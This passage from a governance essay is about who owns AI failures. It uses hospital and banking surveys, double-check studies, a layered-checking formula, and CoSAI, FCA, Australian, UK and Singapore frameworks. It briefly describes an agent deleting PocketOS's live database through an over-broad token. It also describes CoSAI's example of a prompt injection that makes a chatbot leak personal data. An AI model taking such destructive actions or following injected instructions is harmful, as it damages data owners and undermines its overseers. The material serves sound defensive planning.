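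Testing has since become more common. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found that the share of hospitals testing all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and for bias from 44% to 57%. Other hospitals tested only some of their models. Nong's percentages are close to the 2023 figures for "all or most", so they probably leave out hospitals that tested only a few.

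One person, usually the chief information officer, answered for each hospital. In 2024, 82% reported at least some testing for accuracy, about 3% reported none, and 15% did not know. For bias, 21% did not know whether there had been any testing. Hospitals where the respondent did not know may still have tested their software, but the results are not reaching the person best informed about it.

Hospitals in the same survey also reported who was accountable for evaluating the models. Three-quarters named more than one body, and a quarter named four. The most common answers were a committee for predictive AI (66%) and department heads (60%), while 41% named IT staff. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model. Some hospitals may work that way, but each body may instead be relying on the others to check, and the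 survey did not cover which of them looks at the results.

These figures cover only predictive models. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI by 2025, most often to write up recorded conversations between clinicians and patients. A hospital can compare a sepsis prediction with the patient's later condition, but if a note leaves out an allergy the patient mentioned, only someone who was in the room or listens to the recording can notice.

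Instructions also affect what an owner notices. Nurses in a simulated chemotherapy clinic used two different checklists to look for four types of error, and they found between none and 90% of a given type. Step-by-step instructions worked better than general reminders. A buyer told to "look for the renewal clause and write down the notice period" is therefore more likely to find an omission than one told to "check the output".

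Sometimes the owner doesn't know where to look because colleagues hide their use of AI. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) describes interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists widely used AI for drafting and translation but were reluctant to mention it in case it made them look lazy. An editor in such a newsroom who has agreed to catch AI errors can't tell which articles need the extra check.

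### Authority and the moral crumple zone

Some people can see a failure but may not stop it, and others get blamed for a failure they could neither see nor stop. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the second situation after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person with limited control over an automated system who takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

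One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from the level in a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

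A presidential commission found deeper problems at the plant but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but their instruments had misled them. The managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that set off the accident, and chose not to shut down the reactor to deal with it. The operators thus failed the test of sight, and the managers held the decision that might have prevented the accident.

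The safety driver in a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 was in a similar position. Her job was to watch the car's systems and take over in an emergency. When Elish wrote, the driver faced possible manslaughter charges, although other people had designed the car and decided how to test it.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes Elish on who gets blamed when autopilots are involved. If an autopilot has not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognises, the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame. Similarly, developers can leave a doctor with the blame for a missed tumour by excusing the miss as within the stated error rate. The paper adds that a "human in the loop", a person who reviews or approves what the AI does, can shift liability to users and contractors while providers disclaim responsibility for any later harm.

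People also seem inclined to blame whoever works with the machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that merely pairing a person with an AI system leads others to hold that person more responsible, even when this is unwarranted. The paper describes a possible benefit, that responsibility may not disappear altogether, but also the risks of unfair blame and "distorted learning from failures". For example, a firm that blames its buyer for a missing clause may not ask why nobody tested the assistant.

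To tell a real owner from a moral crumple zone, a reviewer can ask what the person could have done differently at the time, with the information and permissions they had. If the answer is "nothing" or "only by breaking a rule", they were an owner in name only. Ye proposes a similar check for decisions that AI has helped to shape. Somebody must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and take responsibility for correcting it. An academic who submits a model's objections as a peer review is formally responsible for them but may be unable to defend any of them. Ye argues for this check but has not tested it. A manager can easily try it by picking one recent decision and asking its owner to defend it without the AI's help.

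### Time

Suppose the firm in the contract case makes its head buyer the owner of missing clauses. The buyer has the original contracts and may reject any summary, and so passes the first two tests. But reading a 40-page contract at two minutes a page takes 80 minutes. If 30 contracts arrive each week, checking them takes 40 hours, which is the buyer's entire working week.

Bara (2026) describes a "validation paradox" in *HAIF*, a proposed method for managing teams that work with AI. Organisations adopt AI to save their most skilled people time, but those same people are needed to check its work properly. An AI system can write a 20-page report in seconds that takes hours to check. Bara's first principle is that every AI output should have a named human owner, which on its own would only add to those hours. Bara has not yet tested the method in a workplace.

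The best evidence of what happens when output outgrows the time for checking comes from a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer completed with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

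| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that got a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an automated tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

Each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, because the unreviewed share nearly tripled and the total number of pull requests more than tripled.

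Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, as the number of reversals rose more slowly than the number of pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviews may have been good enough, or the human reviews may not have been catching much. He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

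A low reversal rate is reassuring about mistakes people notice. Someone has to find a fault before anyone can reverse it, so faults of a type nobody owns could accumulate without affecting the rate. The company also gave its staff unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, which makes it a favourable case.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that by June 2026, human reviewers at 224 organisations that develop AI were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as in early 2024, and 46% as many for other code. Because comments fell for both, AI-written code can't be the whole explanation, and some reviewers may have found less to criticise. Checking only whether a reviewer had signed off would have shown little change, since the share of non-AI changes with a formal human review stayed at about 80%. The share for AI-assisted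 changes was typically eight percentage points lower.

### Why another layer may not help

When managers worry that an owner is too weak, they often add another layer of checking. Whether that helps depends on which errors the new layer can catch. Let p_i be the share of all errors that belong to type i, and let c_ij be the fraction of that type that layer j catches. If the layers miss errors of a given type independently of one another, the share that escapes them all is:

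share that escapes = Σ_i p_i × Π_j (1 − c_ij)

For each type of error, we multiply together the fractions that the layers miss, then multiply the result by that type's share of all errors. The sum across all types is the fraction of all errors that escapes every layer.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors of four types. Three layers each catch 90% of a different type and none of the others, and nobody looks for the fourth.

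| Type of error | Number | Caught by | Escape three layers | Escape after a fourth general layer | Escape if the unowned type gets an owner instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented clause | 400 | Layer 1 | 40 | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong date | 300 | Layer 2 | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| Leaked personal data | 200 | Layer 3 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Missing clause | 100 | Nobody | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 190 | 109 | 100 |

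The three layers let 190 of the 1,000 errors escape, even though each is 90% effective, because each layer's 90% applies only to its own type of error. The first layer, for example, catches just 36% of all 1,000 errors. A manager who hears only that all three layers are 90% effective might multiply the three failure rates, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, and expect one error in 1,000 to escape. Anyone reading a success rate therefore needs to know which errors it covers.

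A fourth layer that catches 90% of the three owned types would reduce the total to 109 errors. A fifth like it would reduce the total to about 101, but adding more could never bring it below 100, because none of these layers checks for missing clauses. Without the extra layers, one owner who catches 90% of the missing clauses would reduce the total to 100. With both the fourth layer and the new owner, only 19 errors would escape.

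Naming a new owner helps only if that owner catches the errors. If an overworked buyer catches only 10% of the missing clauses, 180 errors still escape, even though every row of the coverage table now has an owner. In this example, the owner must catch more than 81% of the missing clauses to prevent more errors than the fourth layer would. If the unowned type made up only ten of the 1,000 errors, the general layer would be the better choice, unless those ten did far more damage than the others. An organisation that can estimate the damage should use each type's share of the total harm for p_i instead of its share of the errors.

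### When a second checker makes things worse

The formula also assumes that the layers miss errors independently and that adding one doesn't change the others. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, challenged both assumptions in 2004 in an argument about guarding nuclear sites. Extra guards can share the weaknesses of the existing ones, and each is another person who might help a thief. Guards may also relax because they expect their colleagues to be alert. Managers who feel safer may take bigger risks. For example, a company that buys a monitoring tool might then give its AI agent permission to delete data. Sagan shows how redundancy can reduce safety, but not how often it does.

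The second of these effects, which Sagan calls social shirking, can cancel the benefit even when it isn't extreme. A checker who catches 90% of errors lets 10% through. If adding a second checker makes both relax until each catches only 65%, about 12% get through, even if their misses are independent. The pair does worse than the single checker whenever each catches less than about 68%.

Hospitals have tested this more thoroughly than most organisations, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines. In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses, in which the second nurse works without hearing the details from the first. The nurses did this for only 36. For 3,296 others, one nurse told the other what to expect, for example by naming the drug.

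When the rules required a double-check, making one had no detectable effect on the error rate, which was 72 per 100 doses with the check and 71 without. An error was any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. When the check was optional, the rate was 29 per 100 doses if nurses made it and 37 if they didn't. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for an optional check, so some may have asked when they felt unsure. Each double-check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, and the required ones used an estimated 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

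Defenders of double-checking can fairly reply that the Sydney study can't show whether independent checks work, because the nurses almost never made them as the policy described. The wider evidence is also thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, rated only three as good, and just one of those found fewer errors with double-checking. In its response, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organisation, agreed that good studies were scarce but still recommended independent checks for carefully chosen cases.

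Experiments give that position some support. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) planted a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. Seven of 21 pairs of nurses who double-checked found the error, compared with two of 22 pairs who checked singly. The second check helped, but two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the error.

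A larger simulation in 2026 tested truly independent checks with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Nurses working alone found 66.3% of the planted errors, and with an independent second check they found 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been statistically independent, the formula would have given almost 89%, so the second nurse added only about half the expected benefit. Only experienced nurses did better in pairs, finding 82.5% of errors compared with 63.2% alone. Nurses with under five years' experience did not improve in pairs, and they found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they went first in a pair, which fits Sagan's argument about shirking.

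In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, double-checking stopped none of the 29 errors that nurses could have caught at that stage. In 14 cases, the nurses discussed the step that was wrong without noticing the mistake. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, lists the usual reasons why nurses skip or shorten the check, including interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse, most of which are failures of the time test.

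The hospital results don't transfer directly to AI, because a nurse could compare the syringe with a written order, and an AI summary often has no such standard beside it. They still warn against approval processes in which the project team presents its test results and the working group agrees with them, because seeing those results first primes the working group's check. In an independent check, the working group would read ten contracts and write down the important clauses before seeing the summaries.

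### Planting errors

Few organisations know the values of c_ij for their own layers, but they can estimate them by planting errors. The firm could take the summaries of 20 old contracts, delete an important clause from each, and mix them into the buyer's ordinary work over a month. Someone other than the buyer would keep a list of the altered summaries and remove them before anyone relies on them. The firm should tell staff that it runs such tests, since the exercise may otherwise look like a trap, but it should not tell them when.

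Twenty examples give only a rough estimate. A buyer who finds 18 of them might catch anywhere from about 68% to 99% of missing clauses in general. But 20 can be enough to show that someone is an owner in name only, because a person who finds none of them is very unlikely to be catching more than about one in six.

The same exercise can test whether the named owners have the authority and time to act. If the buyer finds several omissions in a week, the firm can record whether anyone stops using the assistant and how long that takes. The planted summaries should arrive when the buyer is busy, because a test on a quiet afternoon would show only what the buyer catches with time to spare. For an agent that acts within seconds, the firm should run the exercise on a copy of the system that has no access to live data.

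A perfect score on missing clauses is no evidence that the named owner would catch other errors, such as a clause that the summary misinterprets. The firm would have to plant those too, and it can plant only the kinds of error that someone has already thought of.

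## Choosing who takes over an unowned failure

Once an organisation knows which failures have no owner, and which have an owner who could not handle them, it has to decide who takes them on. It can give each failure a single owner, give several parties the same duty, or make one party responsible for whatever the others leave unhandled. All three designs are already in use, partly outside AI, and they go wrong in different ways.

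### One owner for each component

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a project of the standards body OASIS. The central principle of its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (26 May 2026) is that there should be "exactly one accountable party per component". When a system from several suppliers fails, CoSAI expects the suppliers to blame each other while nobody contains the damage. If each component has one named party responsible for it, staff know whom to call.

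CoSAI's five layers divide the technology rather than the people who oversee it. The last column shows who CoSAI expects to produce the evidence for each layer.

| Layer | What it includes | Accountable party |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Industry rules, company policy, staff training | The organisation using the system |
| Information | Data, its classification and its origin | The organisation and the model provider |
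| Application | The product built around the model, its safeguards and connections | The application developer and the agent provider |
| Platform | Computing power and the software that runs the model | The cloud provider and the model provider |
| Model | Training, testing and documentation | The model provider |

In CoSAI's main example, a prompt injection (an attack that inserts instructions into the text a model processes) gets past a customer service chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for how vulnerable the model is to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for keeping the damage from spreading to other customers' systems. The application developer should have checked the chatbot's inputs and kept it from accessing personal data. The organisation that deployed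 the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could access, and planning for incidents. Investigators can then ask which controls failed and who must repair each one, which is more useful than asking whose fault it was.

The example works because each control belongs to one party. Suppose instead that the organisation classifies a "delivery notes" field as harmless because it normally contains remarks such as "leave with neighbour". As instructed, the developer lets the chatbot read every field classified as harmless. Some customers have typed their door codes into the notes, and the chatbot reveals them. The classification was reasonable and the access control worked as designed, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the two were safe together.

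CoSAI's tables are less definite where companies' responsibilities meet. Three of the five layers have two accountable parties. Where a customer builds agents on a supplier's platform, the customer's part in coordinating several agents is marked "Shared". Responsibility for the documents that a model retrieves is also marked "Shared" on rented platforms, although those documents can contain a prompt injection. For an application that combines models from several companies, the accountable party is "Model Providers". For the most autonomous agents, the agent provider and the application developer share accountability for what the agent does. CoSAI has probably described these cases accurately, because several companies do control them, but they are also the cases in which people most need to know whom to contact.

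One remedy is to give the connection between components an owner, as if it were a component itself. In the simulation where five customer service agents together exceeded a $40 cap, someone could have owned the total paid to each customer. This is harder in a large system, because ten components have 45 possible pairs and some failures involve three components. No organisation will name an owner for every combination.

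CoSAI also recommends a committee with a lead for each layer and an accountable executive sponsor. The sponsor is the natural owner of a failure between layers, but CoSAI doesn't explicitly assign such failures to the sponsor. It leaves penalties for neglecting a duty to contracts, company policy and the law.

### A map of managers' duties

British financial regulation comes close to giving each responsibility a single owner, but it allows exceptions. *SYSC 25 Senior managers and certification regime*, a chapter of the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook, requires banks, most large insurers and some other financial firms to keep a "management responsibilities map". The map must describe who manages what, who reports to whom and, where people share or divide a responsibility, how they do so. One purpose is to let the regulator identify who is accountable if something goes wrong.

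If a firm gives a responsibility prescribed by the regulator to two managers jointly, or splits it between them, a binding rule requires the map to include the reasons. The better-known idea that the map should show "no gaps" is only guidance, as is the recommended checklist confirming that someone holds each prescribed responsibility. For a small, simple firm, the map may fit on one sheet of paper.

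A company could easily adopt the duty to give reasons by letting two people own the same failure type only if they write down why. A good reason would be that one of them works nights. If they write that they are both interested in it, that suggests neither has agreed to do the checking.

A map of senior managers can be complete and still fail to reveal an unowned failure, because its entries are broad. The FCA lists 33 examples of business activities to help firms find omissions, but warns that the list is not comprehensive. It includes information technology (including cybersecurity) and the management of outside suppliers, but has no entry for AI. An agent that a bank rents from a supplier could fall under either heading. Even if the map names a manager for both, it may not show whether anyone on that manager's staff checks what the agent's tokens can do, so the bank would still need a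 coverage table beneath the map.

### Several parties with the same duty

Australian workplace safety law, by contrast, is based on the assumption that several businesses will often have a duty over the same danger. A builder, a subcontractor and the agency that supplied a worker may all owe that worker a safe site. None of them can transfer its duty to another under the 2011 model law, which states and territories enact in their own versions. Safe Work Australia, the national policy agency, warns businesses not to assume that someone else will deal with a problem, "even if it seems they're the one that should".

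Overlapping duties alone would repeat the conditions at Grenfell Tower, where several firms and the council were involved with the same wall. The Australian law therefore also requires each duty holder to consult, cooperate and coordinate with everyone else who has a duty in the same matter, as far as is reasonably practicable. Safe Work Australia's *Duty to consult, cooperate and coordinate with other duty holders* recommends starting during planning or contract negotiations. The parties should agree who will control each risk, how, and by when, and it is good practice to write this down. The party with the most influence over a risk will usually be best placed to manage it, so one party may do most of the managing. The others keep their duties, so they have a reason to check whether that party is managing the risk.

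The first conviction for failing to consult came in South Australia in 2016. A non-profit organisation had placed a roofer with a roofing contractor, and the roofer was severely injured when guttering touched high-voltage power lines. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, the court found that the site's safety audit was inadequate, that no safety measures were in place, and that the power lines should have been easy to notice.

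The non-profit had about 260 apprentices with 100 host employers, and its field officers visited the site every three weeks. The court accepted that the non-profit had to rely to some extent on the people on site. But "there remained the duty to consult with other duty holders", and the non-profit had not met it. The maximum fine was $100,000. The court thought $20,000 was appropriate and reduced it to $12,000, partly because the non-profit had pleaded guilty and improved its procedures.

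Many commentators had expected prosecutors never to use this section of the law by itself. The case shows that a party some distance from the danger can commit an offence just by not consulting the others, even if the court considers it "an exemplary employer". A working group that approves an AI system and never speaks to the project team again is in a comparable position, though no similar law punishes it. The conviction is much weaker evidence that consultation prevents accidents, because it followed an injury and doesn't show how often other businesses consult.

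The law firm reports that small businesses have also used the duty to make more powerful businesses discuss safety when they were reluctant to. A customer of a large AI vendor would often like to do the same, but outside workplace safety it would have to negotiate that right in its contract.

### Turning liability gaps into overlaps

In *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) propose extending the idea of overlapping duties to the law on AI. They observe that designing, deploying and using an AI system are no longer separate stages, because vendors update products already in use and users' data may help train the next version. They argue that if responsibility overlaps in practice, liability should overlap too.

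They describe four kinds of liability gap. In the first, nobody is liable. In the second, the wrong party is liable, typically the person nearest the machine. In the third, several parties could be liable but escape by blaming one another. In the fourth, each party relies on whichever country's law suits it best. Their example of the first is a self-learning drone that swerves to avoid an airliner and crashes into someone on the ground. The operator could not influence the manoeuvre, and the manufacturer can say that the drone did exactly what it should.

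Custers and colleagues would presume that everyone involved is liable unless they can prove they had no control. Showing that they did nothing would not be enough. A court would then divide the liability in proportion to each party's control. The drone's maker, seller and operator would all have to explain what they could have done to prevent the crash. Where the technology is so autonomous that even this leaves nobody liable, Custers and colleagues would add fiduciary duties, the strict duties of care and loyalty that a lawyer owes a client.

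For an organisation, the most practical part of the proposal is a duty to report a problem without having to solve it. An engineer who notices an environmental risk may have no power to change the product but can tell somebody who does. In the online shop with the refund agent, support staff corrected any unfair refusals they saw, but the project team never learned how many there were. Reporting each one would take the staff a minute and would not make them responsible for repairing the agent.

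Custers and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. Companies may resent the extra liability. They may avoid new projects, or avoid learning how a system works so that they can later deny having controlled it. The parties may argue about their shares, and highly autonomous systems may still leave gaps. Deliberate ignorance is the most serious of these drawbacks for oversight, because unowned failures are hard to find even when people are willing to look. Custers and colleagues suggest mandatory training and clear policies as a counterweight. Their proposal is an argument about what the law should be, and nobody has tested it.

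### A default owner

A default owner must act on any failure type that nobody else owns. This spares the organisation from having to predict every failure, because a new one already has an owner when someone discovers it.

The Building Safety Act 2022, which the British Parliament passed after the Grenfell fire, comes close to this design. It applies to occupied residential buildings in England that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Anyone who owns the common parts of such a building, or has to repair them, is an "accountable person" and must manage the risks of fire and structural failure in their part. If there are several, the one who owns or must repair the structure and exterior is also the "principal accountable person" and must register the building and prepare its safety case. For building work, separate regulations require the client to appoint a principal designer and,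 where there are several contractors, a principal contractor.

Ownership and repair duties determine who the principal accountable person is, so nobody has to volunteer. A particular party is legally responsible for an occupied building's exterior, even if everyone involved believes that someone else is looking after it. The Act divides responsibility among separate accountable persons, but it requires them to cooperate and requires one party to consider the building as a whole.

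Singapore's guidance for companies makes the organisation that deploys an AI agent responsible by default. Under the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published in January 2026, organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, "remain accountable for the agents' behaviours and actions". A deployer should clarify in its contracts which obligations its suppliers accept. If the contracts leave gaps, it should reconsider whether the risk is tolerable. It can look for another supplier, build something itself or give the agent less to do, but it can't treat the gap as the supplier's responsibility.

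IMDA also illustrates how a company might divide the work internally. Leaders set the permitted uses and the limits on data. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, security teams set basic safeguards and look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report faults. No group is assigned the failures that fall outside these duties, so a company that follows this example still needs to name a default owner. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the May revision separated the duties of platform providers from those of system providers and application developers. That should leave fewer failures to the deployer by default.

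Custers and colleagues mention an older example from air travel. Under the Montreal Convention, an international treaty, a passenger can claim against the airline without finding out which company caused the harm. The airline can then sue that company, but it rarely does, because lawsuits are expensive and may put valuable contracts at risk. The company at fault may therefore pay nothing and have less reason to improve. A default owner inside a firm can likewise give colleagues less reason to improve, if they learn that someone else will always fix the failures they cause.

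### Waiting for each other or blaming one person

People tend to relax when others are also checking, which Sagan called social shirking. This gives supporters of single ownership a good argument against overlap.

Splitting the cost of a failure can weaken the motive to prevent it, even if nobody is lazy. Suppose a failure would cost $900,000 and has a 1% chance of happening each year, for an expected loss of $9,000 a year. A check that would prevent it costs $4,000 a year. A single party that bears the whole loss saves money on average by paying for the check. If three parties bear equal shares, each expects to lose only $3,000 a year, so none has a financial reason to pay $4,000 alone. All three would gain by splitting the cost of the check, at about $1,333 each, but they would have to agree to share it.

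The Australian law deals with this quite well. Each business has its own duty and faces its own penalty, which does not shrink because others have the same duty, and the businesses must talk to each other. The proportional liability that Custers and colleagues propose divides the loss between the parties, so it depends more on them cooperating voluntarily. They expect it to encourage cooperation, but it could equally encourage each party to collect evidence against the others.

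Supporters of overlap can answer that a single owner sees only one side of a boundary. The broken steelworks signal stood between two departments whose duties were clear elsewhere, and it stayed broken because there was no agreement on who should repair it. Naming a single owner can also turn that person into a moral crumple zone, who takes the blame for other people's choices. A default owner is especially exposed to this because they receive the failures that nobody understood well enough to assign.

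The evidence does not favour one design for every failure, but it suggests that overlap without consultation is the worst option, because each party is reassured by the others' involvement without benefiting from it. Single ownership is safer where one party can do the job. Nearly every list of failures might be incomplete, so a default owner is almost always needed.

### How far a token's permissions reach

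The designs are easier to compare on one row of a coverage table. An example is the failure type "an access token allows an agent to do more than its task requires", which contributed to the loss of PocketOS's database. The hosting company decides what tokens can do, the customer's project team chooses and stores one, and the coding tool's supplier influences whether the agent can find that token.

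A reviewer looking for a single owner in CoSAI's tables would find two plausible entries. For "identity and access management", the organisation using the system is accountable and the platform provider does the work. For "integration security", the application developer is accountable and the organisation does the work. In a small firm, the organisation and the developer may be the same people, so the project team would be accountable under either entry. The team can replace a broad token with a narrow one only if the host offers narrow ones. Otherwise, it owns that part of the failure in name only.

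Making the host the sole owner fails for a different reason. The host can offer narrow tokens and show what each one permits, but it can't know that a customer wants a particular token only for managing web addresses, or that the customer has left it in a file where an agent will find it.

With overlapping duties, both companies would have to prevent the failure and consult each other. The customer would only have needed to ask "What else can this token do?" and get a correct answer from the host. A host with thousands of customers can't meet with each of them. The owner of a large shopping centre has the same difficulty, and Safe Work Australia says the owner may need written agreements and committees to consult all the shops. A host could do the equivalent by showing customers a page that lists in plain words what a token can do before they create it, and by providing a contact who answers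 questions.

If the deployer is the default owner, the customer has to find the problem and deal with it alone. IMDA recommends checking whether a supplier offers "scoped API keys", which are tokens with limited powers, and restricting the agent's work if the supplier doesn't. It also recommends giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. That rule is more useful than IMDA's suggestion that nobody should be able to give an agent wider permissions than their own, which would not have helped a founder who was entitled to delete the live database.

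| Design | Who must act | What it does well | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | Project team | One person reviews every token | The team can't create a type of token that the host doesn't offer |
| Overlapping duties | Host and project team | The host's knowledge reaches the customer | Each may wait for the other to ask or explain |
| Default owner | Deploying company | Someone can restrict the agent today | Every customer repeats work that the host could do once |

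The last entry can take a lot of time. If 1,000 customers each spend two hours checking what their tokens can do, they spend 2,000 hours in total. If the host could build narrower tokens in 300 hours, that would take less time overall, although customers would still have to choose the right token.

This row is best split in two. The host should own "no token is narrow enough for a common task", and the project team should own "we chose or kept a token that is too broad". The host should have to explain what each token allows, and the project team should have to ask when the explanation is unclear. If the host refuses its part, the deploying company becomes the default owner and must either keep the agent away from live data or move to another host.

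### Control, information and means

The same reasoning works for other rows. The tests of authority, sight and time that show whether an existing owner can cope also help to choose a new one. The organisation can ask who controls the failure, who has information about it, and who has the means to act, including time, money and skill. If one party has all three, it should own the failure alone. Otherwise, the organisation can move them to one party or divide the duties to match.

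The party that controls the system should usually be the one to act, because information and money are easier to transfer than control. A vendor can send a customer its test results in an afternoon, but the customer can't retrain the vendor's model. In *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, a summary of discussions among people from industry, government and universities, Norhashim similarly says that developers are often best placed to make the change when a fault affects a whole system. The participants also compared developers with suppliers of raw materials and with makers of components. A developer whose design choices shape the final product may be the only party that knows its flaws, which is a reason to expect more of that developer. If the details are public, as with some open-source models, the customer can find out more for itself.

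For the online shop's five unowned failures, the choice might look like this. The shop has made its head of operations the default owner.

| Unowned failure | Who has what | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Double refunds | The project team can see both refund systems and block a second payment | Project team alone |
| Misread return status | Warehouse staff know what "return opened" means; the project team controls how the agent reads it | Project team acts; warehouse staff must explain the labels and report changes |
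| Unequal refusals | Nobody has counted the refusals | Head of operations, who pays for a count before assigning the rest |
| Customers never repaid | Support staff have the addresses; only the head of operations can approve the money | Head of operations decides; support staff contact the customers |
| Lost skill | Support staff need paid hours to practise without the agent | Head of operations provides the hours; the support manager runs the practice |

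The shop has not given any of these failures to two equal owners, because none is dangerous enough for the extra checking to justify the risk that each owner waits for the other to act. It might decide differently about an agent that could permanently delete customers' records. That mistake would be severe and hard to undo, so the project team and the hosting company should both have to prevent it, with independent controls. For instance, the project team could deny the agent permission to delete records, and the host could delay every deletion.

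Of these conditions, organisations most often forget to supply the means. It can help to apply an argument that Custers and colleagues make about liability, that those who benefit from an activity should bear some of the responsibility for it. If the refund agent saves the shop 60 hours of staff time a week, the shop can spend five of those hours checking what the agent does. A manager who says there is no time to check is then deciding how much of the saving to keep.

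Bargaining power also matters when the right owner is another company. Norhashim reports that banks negotiate specific terms with AI developers because regulators hold the banks directly liable for failures. Smaller customers may get a standard contract that they can only accept or refuse. They should still ask for specific terms, because if the vendor refuses, they will know which failures they have to own by default. They shouldn't list the vendor as the owner of a failure before it agrees.

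A default owner needs enough authority to instruct the teams on both sides of a boundary. If the shop chose a junior analyst, the project team and the warehouse could both ignore the analyst's requests. The role also needs a limit, or others will use it to hand off work they would rather not do. The shop could require the head of operations to make a new failure safe within one working day, switching off the agent if necessary, and to find a permanent owner within 30 days. The head of operations would remain responsible for the failure until the permanent owner accepts it.

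### What to put in a handover clause

A handover clause records that one party is passing responsibility for a type of failure to another, and that the other accepts it. It can be a paragraph in a contract or half a page signed by two colleagues. This example covers the project team's half of the token failure at an invented firm, where Tom Ekwall, the operations manager, has been the default owner.

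| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure type | We choose or keep a token that allows an agent to do more than its task requires |
| Duties that pass | Preventing, detecting and stopping the failure |
| Duties that stay | Ekwall still has to restore lost data and tell customers |
| New owner's acceptance | Maria Lund, infrastructure lead, has read this page and agrees |
| Start | 9 a.m. on 1 March; Ekwall remains the owner until then |
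| Information | A list of all tokens, what each can do and where it is; known problems; the two that worry Ekwall most, and why |
| Authority | Lund may cancel any token without asking, even if this stops work |
| Time and money | Four hours a week, and the cost of a second hosting account for tests |
| Duty to report | Ekwall forwards warnings from the hosting company on the day they arrive |
| If Lund cannot do it | She tells Ekwall, who takes the duties back the same day |

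The FCA's rules on handovers between senior managers explain why the information row includes Ekwall's worries. A firm must take all reasonable steps to give a new manager the material needed to do the job. Under the guidance, this should include "judgement and opinion, not just facts and figures", and should identify what to deal with first. The previous manager should contribute what they know, for example in a handover certificate. Lund might need a month to understand an accurate list of 40 tokens, but she would know where to begin if Ekwall wrote, "I think the backup script's token can delete everything, but I never checked".

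The row on retained duties matters most when the clause is between two companies. Under the Australian law, businesses may agree on who will do the work, but the agreement can't reduce anyone's legal duty. The party that hands over the work must therefore keep a way to check whether the other is doing it. A clause under which the host "takes full responsibility for tokens" may lead the customer to stop checking, even though the customer still chooses which token the agent gets.

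Lund should be able to refuse. If she says that four hours a week isn't enough, or that she can't cancel a token belonging to the sales department, Ekwall has learned that she would have been the owner in name only. He can give her more time, get her the missing permission or keep the duties himself, but he should not enter her name in the table until she agrees.

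## Keeping the assignments true as systems change

Suppose the online shop's project team takes on the misread return status and sets the refund agent to pay only when the warehouse system shows "return received". Three months later the warehouse hires a new courier, whose software marks a parcel as received when the driver collects it. The agent starts refunding goods that are still in a van. Warehouse staff had promised to report any new label, but only the meaning of the existing label has changed. The coverage table still lists the project team as the owner, and the team still believes its fix works.

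Assignments go out of date like this because they depend on facts that other people can change, such as what the system can reach, what its data mean and who still works there. The person who makes the change may never have seen the table.

Anthropic took much longer to notice a similar problem. In August 2026 it disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It then had to raise its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons.

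### Events that reopen a row

| Event | What may no longer be true | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
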